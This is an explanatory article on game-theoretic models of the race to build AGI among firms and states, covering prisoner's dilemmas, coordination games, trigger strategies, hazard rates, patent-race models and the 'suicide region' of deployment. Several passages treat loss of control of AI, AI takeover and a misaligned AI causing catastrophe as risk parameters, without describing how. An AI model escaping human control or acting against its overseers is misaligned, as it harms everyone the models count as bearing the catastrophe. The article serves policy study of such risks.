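# Dynamic game models of the race to AGI among unequal developers

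## What a game model of the AGI race contains

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work that people do. Economists and political scientists use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, to study the competition to build AGI. The players in their models are developers, which may be states or private laboratories. Each developer decides over time how fast to advance and, in some models, how much to spend on safety and whether to keep to an agreement to go slowly. A developer is racing if it advances as fast as it can whatever the risk, and pacing if it advances no faster than safety work allows, which can include pausing.

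Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for pacing in September 2026. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that the heads of rival American firms soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back international work on the necessary tools. The obstacle is that if one firm slows down, a rival may press ahead. Whether fear of this prevents pacing depends on details such as how soon the rival would notice and what it stands to lose, and a model must specify each of them.

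### The parts of a dynamic game

The model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* is a simple example with two players, both firms. At every moment, each firm picks an action, which is a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (the maximum). The state is the set of present facts that matter for the future. It consists of the firms' capabilities, A₁ and A₂, and a safety threshold X, which is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. Past actions shape the state, so a firm that runs at speed 1 for two years and then pauses for a year gains two units of capability and keeps them. The threshold rises at a constant speed g, whatever the firms do. If g = 0.4, it rises 1.2 units in those three years, so a firm that started at the threshold ends 0.8 units above it.

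Information is what each player knows when it acts. In the basic version, both firms always see both capabilities. In a variant, new capabilities stay hidden for a while. Payoffs are what the players care about, in this case profit, which rises with a firm's own capability and falls with its rival's.

Discounting represents impatience. In models with separate periods, the discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the present value of one unit of payoff in the next period. Continuous-time models use a discount rate r instead, and a unit of payoff t years away is worth e^(−rt) now. At r = 0.1, a payoff ten years away is worth 37 per cent as much as the same payoff now.

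A strategy specifies a player's action in every situation that could arise. Modellers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Many Nash equilibria depend on threats that no player would carry out, so most work on races uses stricter concepts. A subgame-perfect equilibrium remains a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, which rules out such threats. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which choices depend only on the current state, such as who leads and by how much.

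### Temptation and coordination in a single round

A one-shot game leaves out most of this. The players act once, at the same time, and then the game ends. In the table below, developers A and B each choose to pace or race, and the first number in each cell is A's payoff.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B paces, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paced.

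Now suppose that racing carries a 60 per cent chance of catastrophe, whether one developer races or both do. A catastrophe here is a disaster caused by AI that reduces every player's payoff to zero, so the expected payoffs in every cell where somebody races fall to 40 per cent of their former values.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If its rival paces, A now gets 3 by pacing and 2 by racing, so mutual pacing is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because a developer that paces while its rival races gets 0 instead of 0.4. Game theorists call this a coordination game because each player wants to do what the other does. Mutual pacing fails only if the players doubt each other. With these numbers, the game becomes a coordination game when the risk rises above 40 per cent. At 40 per cent, racing against a pacing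 rival is worth 5 × 0.6 = 3, the same as pacing.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes the same distinction in a richer model. When risk is low relative to the profit from further development, a firm continues regardless of its rival; when risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if the rival stops too. The paper opens with an exchange from January 2026 about whether Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, would support a pause if all his competitors were certain to join it. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These answers fit the coordination game but hardly prove it, because developers prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing in both tables. The tables differ in how a developer would behave once its rivals had stopped, and no developer has yet been in that position.

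### Repetition and the trigger strategy

In a repeated game, the players face the same payoff table every period. This makes it possible to escape the prisoner's dilemma, because a developer can make its future conduct depend on what its rival has done. Under a trigger strategy, a developer holds back as long as everyone has done so, and races once it observes anyone defect by speeding up or cutting safety in breach of the agreement.

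Write C for the payoff per period when both cooperate, D for what a defector gets in the period of its defection, and P for the payoff per period once punishment has begun. A developer that keeps pacing for ever collects

C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ).

A developer that defects now collects D once and P ever after:

D + δP / (1 − δ).

Pacing is at least as good when C / (1 − δ) ≥ D + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and collecting the terms in δ gives the trigger-strategy condition:

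δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − P).

With the payoffs of the first table, D = 5, C = 3 and P = 1, so δ must be at least 2/4 = 0.5 for the agreement to hold. At δ = 0.6, pacing is worth 3/0.4 = 7.5 and defection 5 + 0.6/0.4 = 6.5, so the agreement holds. At δ = 0.4, pacing is worth 5 and defection about 5.7, so the agreement breaks. No harsher threat would help in this table, because a developer can always secure 1 per period by racing. The threat is credible because neither developer gains by stopping alone once both are racing.

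A period in this calculation is the time a defector has before its rival responds, including the time the rival takes to detect the change in behaviour (the monitoring lag). At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a one-year period gives δ = 0.90, and the period would have to last almost seven years for δ to fall to 0.5, so ordinary impatience would not break this agreement. The prospect that the game will end is a much greater threat. If AGI has an even chance of arriving in any given year, and its arrival settles the contest and leaves nothing further to share, then the developers receive next year's payoff only half the time. The effective discount factor is then 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is below 0.5, and both developers defect.

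Trigger strategies are one case of a much wider result, the folk theorem. If the same game continues without a fixed end and the players care enough about the future, almost any pattern of payoffs can arise in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved the version with credible threats. Players must be able to observe past actions. With three or more players, the possible payoffs must also vary enough to let the group reward those who carry out a punishment, a condition called full dimensionality.

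The missing end date matters a great deal. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last period, players have no reason to hold back in that period because they have nothing to lose later. Holding back in the period before it therefore gains them nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Fudenberg and Maskin also showed that cooperation can survive in a long but finite game if each player sees a small chance that its opponent is not acting on the ordinary payoffs.

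The folk theorem has limited use for prediction because it allows many equilibria when developers are patient. Patience therefore makes pacing possible without making it likely. At δ = 0.6, for example, the game in the first table has equilibria in which both developers always pace, both always race, or they take turns racing while the other holds back.

### When the situation itself changes

In a dynamic game, which mathematicians also call a stochastic game when chance plays a part, the players' actions influence which game they face next. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* contains a simple example. Each of two players can give up 1 unit of payoff to give the other a benefit, which is larger in a good state than in a poor one. Under one possible rule, the good state follows only a round in which both cooperated. If the benefits are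 3 and 1.5, a player who defects against a cooperator in the good state gets 3 instead of 2, but in the next round mutual cooperation gives each player only 0.5 instead of 2. The defector faces this loss even if the other player does not retaliate.

One round of mutual cooperation restores the good state in this example. An AGI race cannot be reset this way, because developers do not unlearn what they have built, a leader may finish, and a catastrophe ends the game for everyone. This makes the race a dynamic game, and the folk theorem does not automatically carry over to it. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009) point out in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* that when changes are irreversible, a single deviation can permanently alter which payoffs are attainable. Their folk theorem applies to irreducible games, in which no single player can prevent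 any state from being reached, and it also requires that public signals reveal well enough who deviated. Irreducibility holds in a model where firms gain know-how through sales and lose it through forgetting, but it fails in a model where a catastrophe can end the game.

Irreducibility is only a sufficient condition, so developers may or may not be able to sustain pacing when it fails. But without it, nobody can infer from patience alone that an agreement among AGI developers would hold, so each model has to be solved separately.

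### Hazard rates

Modellers usually describe the catastrophe by a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate at time t is λ(t), the chance of getting through to time T is

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt).

If the hazard is a constant 0.1 per year, the chance of surviving five years is e^(−0.5), or 61 per cent, so the chance of catastrophe is 39 per cent. This is lower than the 50 per cent you would get by adding up five annual risks of 10 per cent, because a catastrophe can happen in the fourth year only if none happened in the first three. If the developers slow down after two years and the hazard drops to 0.02, the hazard over the five years adds up to 0.2 + 0.06 = 0.26, and the chance of survival rises to 77 per cent.

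The effect of a pause depends heavily on what is assumed to drive the hazard. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes from advancing the technology, so it vanishes once the firms stop, and they keep earning from what they already have. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the danger comes from having capabilities above the safety threshold. The firm that ended 0.8 above the threshold, which rises by 0.4 a year, would have to pause for two more years to eliminate the risk. At a constant hazard of 0.1 a year, it would face an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe during that pause.

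A unit of income at time t is worth e^(−rt) × S(t) today, so a constant hazard λ has the same effect as adding λ to the discount rate r. Developers' actions can change the hazard, but not the discount rate.

### From patent races to AGI

Economists first used hazard rates in this setting for a happier event, the discovery of a patentable invention. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz a year later, let each firm choose its research effort once, at the start. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, sets their model out compactly. Firm i's effort xᵢ is its hazard rate of discovery, the first to succeed wins a prize V, and research costs c(xᵢ). The expected payoff is

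xᵢV / (r + x₁ + … + xₙ) − c(xᵢ).

For a prize of 100, a discount rate of 0.1 and an effort of 0.2, a lone firm expects 20/0.3, or about 67, before costs. A rival making the same effort reduces this to 20/0.5 = 40. As more firms enter, each does less research, but the total rises. In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption, having firms pay for research continuously until one succeeds, and found that each firm's rate of effort rises with the number of rivals. This changed the model's apparent lesson about competition, though Vickers cautions that the two results aren't directly comparable, since one concerns a single outlay and the other a rate of spending.

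Reinganum's *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (1982) lets firms adjust their effort as time passes and knowledge accumulates, but in equilibrium effort depends only on time. The chance of success in the next instant depends only on present effort, so past work gives nobody a lead, and Vickers concluded that such models are not properly races. He traced the finding that effort rises steadily to the finite horizon and to the payoffs, which oddly discount the costs but not the prize. If the prize is also discounted and the horizon is distant, effort is constant.

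Race models began to account for the players' relative positions in 1983, with *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues. In their model, a firm's chance of discovery grows with its accumulated experience, and each firm watches the other's progress and decides whether to go on, so a follower with no hope of overtaking may drop out. In Harris and Vickers's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), two players move towards a finishing line, and the eventual winner often behaves as if it had no rival. Their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) adds technological uncertainty, and in that model the leader makes more effort than the follower and efforts rise as the gap narrows.

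In all these models, a firm's worst outcome is to spend money and lose the prize. AGI models add the possibility of a disaster that harms every player, including any that held back. An early example is the 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which developers choose once how much safety to give up for speed. The dynamic models of 2026 combine this shared danger with the older idea of rivals who respond to each other.

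### Income against danger

Every developer in such a model faces an economic-security tradeoff. AI brings income, and against that income stand two dangers, one from a rival's lead and one from the technology itself. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* the flow of profit to firm i, as long as no catastrophe has happened, is

πᵢ = exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), with α > β > 0.

The parameter α measures what a firm gains from its own progress, β measures what it loses from its rival's, and the hazard rate represents the danger from the technology. If α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, one more unit of its own capability raises a firm's profit by 65 per cent, and one more unit of its rival's lowers it by 18 per cent. If both firms advance by one unit, each earns 35 per cent more.

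In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that expects its rival to stay where it is should continue as long as the proportional gain in profit from further development exceeds the hazard rate of catastrophe. If another year of work would add 12 per cent to all later income, the firm continues at a hazard of 8 per cent a year and stops at 15. The discount rate doesn't affect this choice, because the gain and the risk apply to the same future income. The rule counts only the firm's own profits, so a developer that also cared about the harm to everyone else would stop sooner.

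The assumption that α exceeds β may not hold when the players are states. It implies that a race that ends without catastrophe leaves both sides better off, which is plausible for two firms in a growing market. Fudenberg and Koh think that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but a government may fear a rival's military lead more than it values its own extra income. If the two numbers are swapped, so that α = 0.2 and β = 0.5, a unit of progress by both sides lowers both payoffs by 26 per cent, even without counting any risk of catastrophe.

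## Whether two countries gain by racing: the prisoner's dilemma and its rivals

The usual example of two states that may care more about a lead than about income is the United States and China. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models their choice with a few numbers. Each country either paces, taking a baseline path, or races, taking an accelerated path that moves resources away from reducing risk. Both choose at the same time, and exactly one then reaches AGI. That country receives A, the value of being first. The other receives B, which is normally smaller but still positive, because a country can profit from a technology it did not invent.

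If both take the same path, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the country that paces has a smaller chance, x. If either country races, both also lose c, the expected harm from misuse, loss of control or a war between great powers. The table gives country 1's expected payoffs, and country 2's mirror them.

| | Country 2 paces | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 paces | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
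| Country 1 races | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Suppose country 2 paces. By racing, country 1 raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. Its gain is

G = (0.5 − x)(A − B),

and it pays c. So it races if G > c. Now suppose country 2 races. Country 1 again gains G by racing, since its chance of being first rises from x to 0.5, but this time it pays nothing extra, because its rival's racing has already imposed c on both. It therefore races whatever the size of c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if G exceeds c, and a coordination game if c exceeds G.

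If A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, then G = 0.2 × 60 = 12. Costs of 5 and 20 put the countries on opposite sides of the boundary.

| Country's own payoff when | c = 5 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| both pace | 70 | 70 |
| it races alone | 77 | 62 |
| it paces alone | 53 | 38 |
| both race | 65 | 50 |

When c = 5, racing alone yields 77 and mutual pacing yields 70. When c = 20, racing alone yields only 62, so a country that trusts its rival will pace. Compared with racing, pacing gains c − G if the rival also paces and loses G if the rival races, so a country should pace only if it thinks the chance that its rival will pace is at least G/c. That threshold is 60 per cent when c = 20 and 20 per cent when c = 60. Greater danger thus continues to reduce the trust needed for pacing after the game has stopped being a prisoner's dilemma.

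If the harm is a catastrophe that destroys everything both countries would have had, the cost c can also be expressed as the probability q of that catastrophe. In this example, racing alone is worth 82 before the risk is counted, and pacing together is worth 70. The boundary is where the two are worth the same, 82 × (1 − q) = 70, which gives a q of about 15 per cent.

The model's results depend largely on two assumptions. The first is that a single racing country causes all the damage, which is the only reason mutual racing remains an equilibrium even if c is larger than everything a country could win. The second is that somebody is certain to build AGI. If both countries pace, one of them still builds it, more safely, and the other comes second. The model has no outcome in which neither builds it, so it can't show whether two governments would prefer to go without. Abraham and colleagues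 mention that later work could change both assumptions.

### The same game played until AGI arrives

AGI arrives only once, so the countries cannot play the game in the table repeatedly. In the multi-round version, AGI has a fixed chance h of arriving in each round. If it arrives, the countries receive the payoffs above. If it does not, they receive an interim return from ordinary progress in AI and choose again. In the notation of the trigger-strategy condition, the interim return is C for each country if both pace, D for a country that races alone and P for each if both race. On average, there are (1 − h)/h rounds of interim returns before AGI, or four rounds if h = 0.2.

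Abraham and colleagues first let each country commit itself to one path until the end. Mutual pacing is then an equilibrium if

G − c < (C − D) × (1 − h)/h.

They conclude that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. That is true if pacing also has a higher payoff than racing alone in the rounds before AGI arrives (C > D). If racing alone has the higher payoff in those rounds, a long wait makes cooperation harder. Let c = 20 and G = 12 as before, with C = 6 and D = 8. A country that paces is 8 better off when AGI arrives, but gives up 2 in every round until then. If h = 0.4, it gives up 3 on average before AGI arrives, so it paces. If h = 0.1, it gives up 18 on average, so it races, even though the single-round game was a coordination game.

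Matters improve when countries can respond to each other. Suppose both follow a trigger strategy. A country that keeps to the agreement expects

0.5A + 0.5B + C(1 − h)/h.

A country that defects expects

0.5A + 0.5B − c + P(1 − h)/h + hG + (1 − h)(D − P).

The last two terms are the gains from defecting by surprise. The defector benefits from its head start only if AGI arrives in the round it defects, which happens with probability h. Otherwise it earns D instead of P for one round before its rival catches up.

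In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with c = 5, let C = 6, D = 8 and P = 4. If h = 0.2, keeping the agreement is worth 70 + 24 = 94 and defecting is worth 86.6, so the agreement holds. If h = 0.5, keeping it is worth 76 and defecting 77, so it fails. The two are equal at h = 0.44, an average wait of about 2.3 rounds. Whether the agreement holds therefore depends on the expected wait for AGI measured in rounds, where a round is the time a rival takes to respond. If a round is a year, these countries cooperate only while they expect AGI to take more than about 2.3 years. If a round is three months, and interim returns are cut to a quarter, they cooperate as long as the expected wait is more than about seven months.

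The chance h is the same whether the countries race or pace, so racing changes which country reaches AGI first but not when AGI arrives, which is odd for a model of acceleration. The model leaves out governments that hurry to get the benefits sooner and governments that want a delay so that safety research can catch up.

### When a moratorium is a choice

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask whether a moratorium could be in a state's own interest. Their subject is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at virtually all economically relevant work. Each of two states either races or pauses. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs each of them K. If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe; if the winner paused,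 there is none. State i's expected payoff is

(chance that i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)K] + (chance that j wins) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)K],

where s is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

When both choose the same action, a state with a lead of Δ wins with chance z = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). The larger σ is, the less a given lead matters. Racing against a rival that pauses has the same effect as adding 0.15 to one's lead. Writing b = 0.15/σ, a state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

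K ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−b))(1 − z) − 1,

and prefers to pause even against a racing rival if

K ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^b − 1)(1 − z) − 1.

For two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. But a state does better when both pause than when it races alone if K exceeds 1.6, meaning a catastrophe is more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. When K is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states play a coordination game, which the paper calls Trust. When K is above 8.9, each state does best to pause whatever the other does.

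The RAND model has no region like this last one. The region appears here because the danger depends on who wins. A state that pauses while an equal rival races still has an 18 per cent chance of winning, and if it wins there is no catastrophe. Pausing therefore lowers the total risk of catastrophe from 15 per cent to about 12. Because this reduction is small, K has to be very large before an equal state will pause alone.

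A leader has more influence over the risk. With Δ = 0.2, the leader wins 88 per cent of the time if both states make the same choice. If it pauses and the other state races, it still wins 62 per cent of the time, and the risk falls from 15 per cent to below 6 per cent. At K = 2, the leader pauses even though it knows the laggard will race. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion.

A smaller prize for winning makes a pause easier to sustain. With W = 0.7, the threshold falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Raising σ to 0.2 has a similar effect, which the paper attributes to doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all. The formulas don't quite support that reading, because the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them always builds it. A higher σ instead weakens the racer's head start, so that racing alone raises its chance of winning from 50 per cent to only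 68 per cent.

For the same reason, the moratorium in this model is an agreement to develop superintelligence slowly and without risk, rather than never to build it. If two equal states both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely. A treaty that kept everyone from building superintelligence would have different payoffs, so the thresholds above would not apply.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The game is played once, by two states that each act as a single decision-maker, and it ends when one of them succeeds. They expect adding more states would leave less room for a moratorium. They base the 15 per cent on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent likelihood of a disaster on this scale. They also cite open letters, polls and new government safety institutes, mostly from 2023 to 2025, as signs that the perceived cost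 of losing control is rising, although they think the room for a moratorium is still limited. But K is the ratio of the badness of catastrophe to the value of victory, so it need not change if a government becomes both more afraid of AI and more eager to win.

### The case for the prisoner's dilemma

Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), another RAND paper, first models the United States and China in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Their economies grow fastest if both countries cooperate, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated play, and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear only when the model also includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment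 and proliferation.

The finding that repetition makes things worse conflicts with the 2025 RAND model, in which repetition could rescue an agreement. It can do so only if the victim of a defection can punish the defector afterwards. If the defector comes out of one round strong enough to win the next, further rounds increase the temptation to defect.

This is also the main point of the popular argument for racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a country months behind on AGI could be left behind permanently, and that arms control would be unstable because countries could easily break out of it. The writer Hunter Ash added in 2026 that building AGI is the same act as "firing" it, unlike nuclear weapons, which a country can build without using. A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses "trampling" to describe what other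 governments may fear most, that the winner would use its advantage to threaten their country's survival.

In the RAND model, that fear lowers B, which can overturn the result. Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive. If coming second is worth −200 instead of 40, G rises from 12 to 60 in the example, and a shared cost of 20 no longer makes mutual pacing stable. Official language in the United States fits this view of the stakes, as in President Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

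### The case against it

A philosophy teacher's essay of 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, includes the outcome that the other models leave out. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing happens and both get 0. Let winning be worth 1 and losing −1, let q be the chance that the winner loses control of its AI, and let that catastrophe be n times as bad as winning is good. A side that builds alone expects (1 − q) − qn. This is less than 0, and therefore worse than mutual abstention, if

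q > 1/(1 + n).

Above this value the game is a stag hunt, the kind of coordination game found beyond the RAND boundary. A 10 per cent risk is enough to make it a stag hunt if a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent is enough if it is 99 times as bad. Ash thinks that deterrence fails unless the risk is well above 50 per cent. In this model 50 per cent is the right figure only when n = 1, meaning that being dominated by a rival is as bad as losing control of AI.

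The formula does not include the value of losing because nobody comes second if neither side builds. A side that trusts its rival therefore only has to compare building alone with the status quo. In the RAND model, each country still comes second half the time under mutual restraint, and is tempted by the gap between A and B. Much of the dispute comes from this difference. People who are convinced that someone will build AGI anyway see the race as closer to a prisoner's dilemma than people who believe that everyone might stop.

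The fear of losing matters again, however, once a side doubts that its rival will abstain. With q = 20 per cent and n = 9, a side should abstain if it thinks the other is at least 44 per cent likely to do so. If losing is worth −5 instead of −1, that threshold rises to 71 per cent. The game is still a stag hunt, but mutual restraint is much harder to reach. The essay accepts that verification and assurance are the difficult part. Even so, the form of the game affects what an agreement has to achieve. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) dismisses voluntary pauses because they leave the payoffs unchanged. This objection is strong in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt an agreement can work by changing only what each side expects of the other.

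Another criticism concerns how rivals react. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is not in a country's own interest, partly because it makes its opponents more likely to race as well. This argument doesn't apply in a single simultaneous round, because neither side can respond to the other. But if China would pace for as long as the United States did, and race if it raced, then the United States would be choosing between both countries pacing and both racing. In the RAND example with c = 5, mutual pacing is worth 70 to the United States and mutual racing 65, so it should pace even though the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Rendall and colleagues judged in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States has more to lose by starting a race than the single-round game suggests.

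### The estimates that decide the form of the game

Splitting the harm from racing in the RAND model into two parts makes it clearer what is in dispute. Let c₁ be the harm added when one country races, and c₂ the further harm when the other joins in. A country then races against a pacing rival if G > c₁, and against a racing rival if G > c₂. This gives four possible games instead of two.

| | c₂ is less than G | c₂ is more than G |
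|---|---|---|
| c₁ is less than G | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken: each wants to race only if the other paces |
| c₁ is more than G | Coordination game | Pacing is best whatever the rival does |

The original model sets c₂ to zero, so it covers only the left-hand column. With G = 12, c₁ = 20 and c₂ = 15, a country facing a racer gets 38 by pacing and 35 by racing too, so it paces and does not need to trust the other country.

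c₁ should count only the risk of catastrophe that mutual restraint would remove, not the overall risk. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more. If nobody would build the technology without a race, all of that risk counts against racing. If someone would build it anyway, and a slower pace would halve the risk, only 5 percentage points of a 10 per cent risk count. Someone who thinks that AI is very dangerous but that going slowly would hardly help should therefore still expect a prisoner's dilemma.

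G depends on the value of coming second, about which experts disagree widely. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect that the first country to reach superintelligence could take over the world. Others think espionage would make any lead short-lived, and the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. Raising B from 40 to 70 in the example, to represent a technology that spreads quickly, halves G from 12 to 6. A shared cost of 8 would then make mutual pacing stable, which it did not do before.

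The least studied number is c₂, which measures how much a country lowers the total risk by holding back while its rival races. It is large if every additional project adds a separate chance of disaster, and close to zero if one reckless project is enough. The essay's author notes in a comment that pausing could become each side's best choice, whatever the other does, if a loser's misaligned AI could also cause the catastrophe. If each system built has an independent 20 per cent chance of going wrong, a second one raises the total risk from 20 to 36 per cent. With n = 9, a side facing a builder then expects −2.6 if it abstains and −3.24 if it builds too, so it abstains. If only the winner's system can cause the catastrophe, it expects −1.8 from building, so it joins the race. The researchers' estimates on which Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent do not help to choose between these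 cases, because they cover the overall chance of disaster, not the share that one country could remove by holding back alone.

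## Why a larger shared catastrophe may fail to deter deployment

If a developer's rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, the developer's restraint does not lower the total risk, and even the worst catastrophe gives it no reason to let the rival go first. David Tan's *The Suicide Region* (December 2025, revised May 2026) builds its model of the AGI race on this point. It concludes that developers would deploy AGI despite expecting to lose by it, and that a larger catastrophe would not deter them. The model draws on two ideas from the economics of investment, preemption and the value of waiting.

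### What waiting is worth

A firm that can invest now or later, but cannot undo the investment, holds something like a financial option. Investing uses the option up, so the firm should not yet start a project that would only just break even. Economists call this the real options approach. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, derives the rule for a lone firm. If the project's value has no upward trend, the firm should invest once the project is worth β/(β − 1) times its cost, where

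β = ½ + ½√(1 + 8r/σ²).

Here r is the interest rate and σ measures how strongly the value fluctuates. At r = 0.04 and σ = 0.2, β is 2, so the firm waits until the project is worth twice its cost. If σ doubles to 0.4, it waits until the project is worth 3.7 times its cost.

Competition can remove the reason to wait. Suppose the whole prize goes to whichever of two firms invests first. Each wants to invest just before the other, so they end up investing as soon as the project is barely profitable. Preemption means acting earlier than one would like so that a rival does not act first. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) showed that with two firms, the threat of preemption makes the leader and the follower equally well off. *Investment, Uncertainty and Pre-emption* (Mason and Weeds, 2009) found that growing uncertainty raises a lone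 investor's threshold for investing without limit, but raises it only up to a ceiling for a leader who fears preemption.

However, Fudenberg and Tirole also showed that both firms can adopt late in equilibrium if the gain from moving first is small enough. In Weeds's model, investing only starts the research, so the follower can still make the discovery, and the leader's investment prompts the follower to invest sooner. Each firm may therefore hold back for fear of starting a patent race, and both may invest later than a lone firm would. The same parameter values also allow an equilibrium in which one firm invests early only because it fears that the other will. Weeds calls this "attack as a means of defence" and considers it somewhat irrational, since both firms would do better to wait.

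### The cost that cancels

Tan's game has two identical players, and it ends when one of them deploys AGI. V is the economic value of AGI, which fluctuates at random around a trend, I is the cost of deploying it, and D is the loss that a catastrophe inflicts on each player. The probability that AGI is safe after τ years of research is

π(τ) = 1 − e^(−λτ).

If λ = 0.1, this probability reaches 50 per cent after about 7 years and 75 per cent after about 14. If AGI turns out safe, the follower gets a share S of its value. The leader and the follower expect

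L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D.

A player would rather lead than follow if L is greater than F. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs and cancels, which leaves the preemption threshold

V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Deployment is worthwhile in its own right only if L is greater than 0, which gives the survival threshold

V_S = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

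Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. In this region, each player expects to lose by deploying but would still rather deploy than let its rival do so.

With I = 1, S = 0, π = 0.5 and D = 100, the preemption threshold is 2 and the survival threshold is 102. At V = 50, the leader expects a payoff of 25 − 50 − 1 = −26 and the follower expects −50, so a player who is sure its rival is about to deploy gains 24 by deploying first. If D doubles to 200, the payoffs fall to −76 and −100, but the gain is still 24.

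Neither threshold includes the value of waiting, and Tan leaves the best deployment date to later research. In the example, if V stays at 50, λ is 0.1 and the discount rate is 10 per cent, a developer without rivals would do best to wait another 11 years, until π reaches 84 per cent. Deploying then has a present value of 8. If a rival forces the decision now, even the leader gets −26.

The preemption threshold depends on the probability of catastrophe but not on its size, which cancels. If π, the probability that a system is safe, falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the threshold rises from 2 to 4, and at π = 0.02 it reaches 50. Tan claims that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that shows the danger, would not slow the race. This holds if the disaster only convinces developers that D is larger. If it also convinces them that their systems are less likely to be safe, it raises the threshold, though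 not by much unless they come to see safety as very unlikely.

Two steps in the printed proofs need correcting, although the thresholds themselves are right. To prove that the region exists, Tan rearranges V_P < V_S and arrives at D > (πV(1 − 2S) − I)/(1 − π). This contains V, although neither threshold does. The correct result, for S below one half, is

D > SI / ((1 − 2S)(1 − π)),

so if S = 0, the region exists whenever D is positive. The printed condition answers a different question. If S = 0, it determines whether a particular V lies below the survival threshold, and at V = 50 it requires D to exceed 48.

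The other slip is a sign error. Tan defines the width of the region as V_P − V_S and finds that it increases with D, but that difference is negative and decreases as D grows. The width is V_S − V_P, which grows by (1 − π)/((1 − S)π) for each unit of D, or by exactly 1 in the example. The region widens only because its upper edge moves. Players deploy from V = 2 whether D is 100 or 200, and a larger D only turns more of those deployments into losing ones.

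### If the rival is not about to deploy

F is what a player gets once its rival has deployed. If neither ever deploys, both get 0. The table shows the choice at V = 50, assuming each player has an even chance of being first if both try to deploy at once.

| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −50, −26 |
| A deploys | −26, −50 | −38, −38 |

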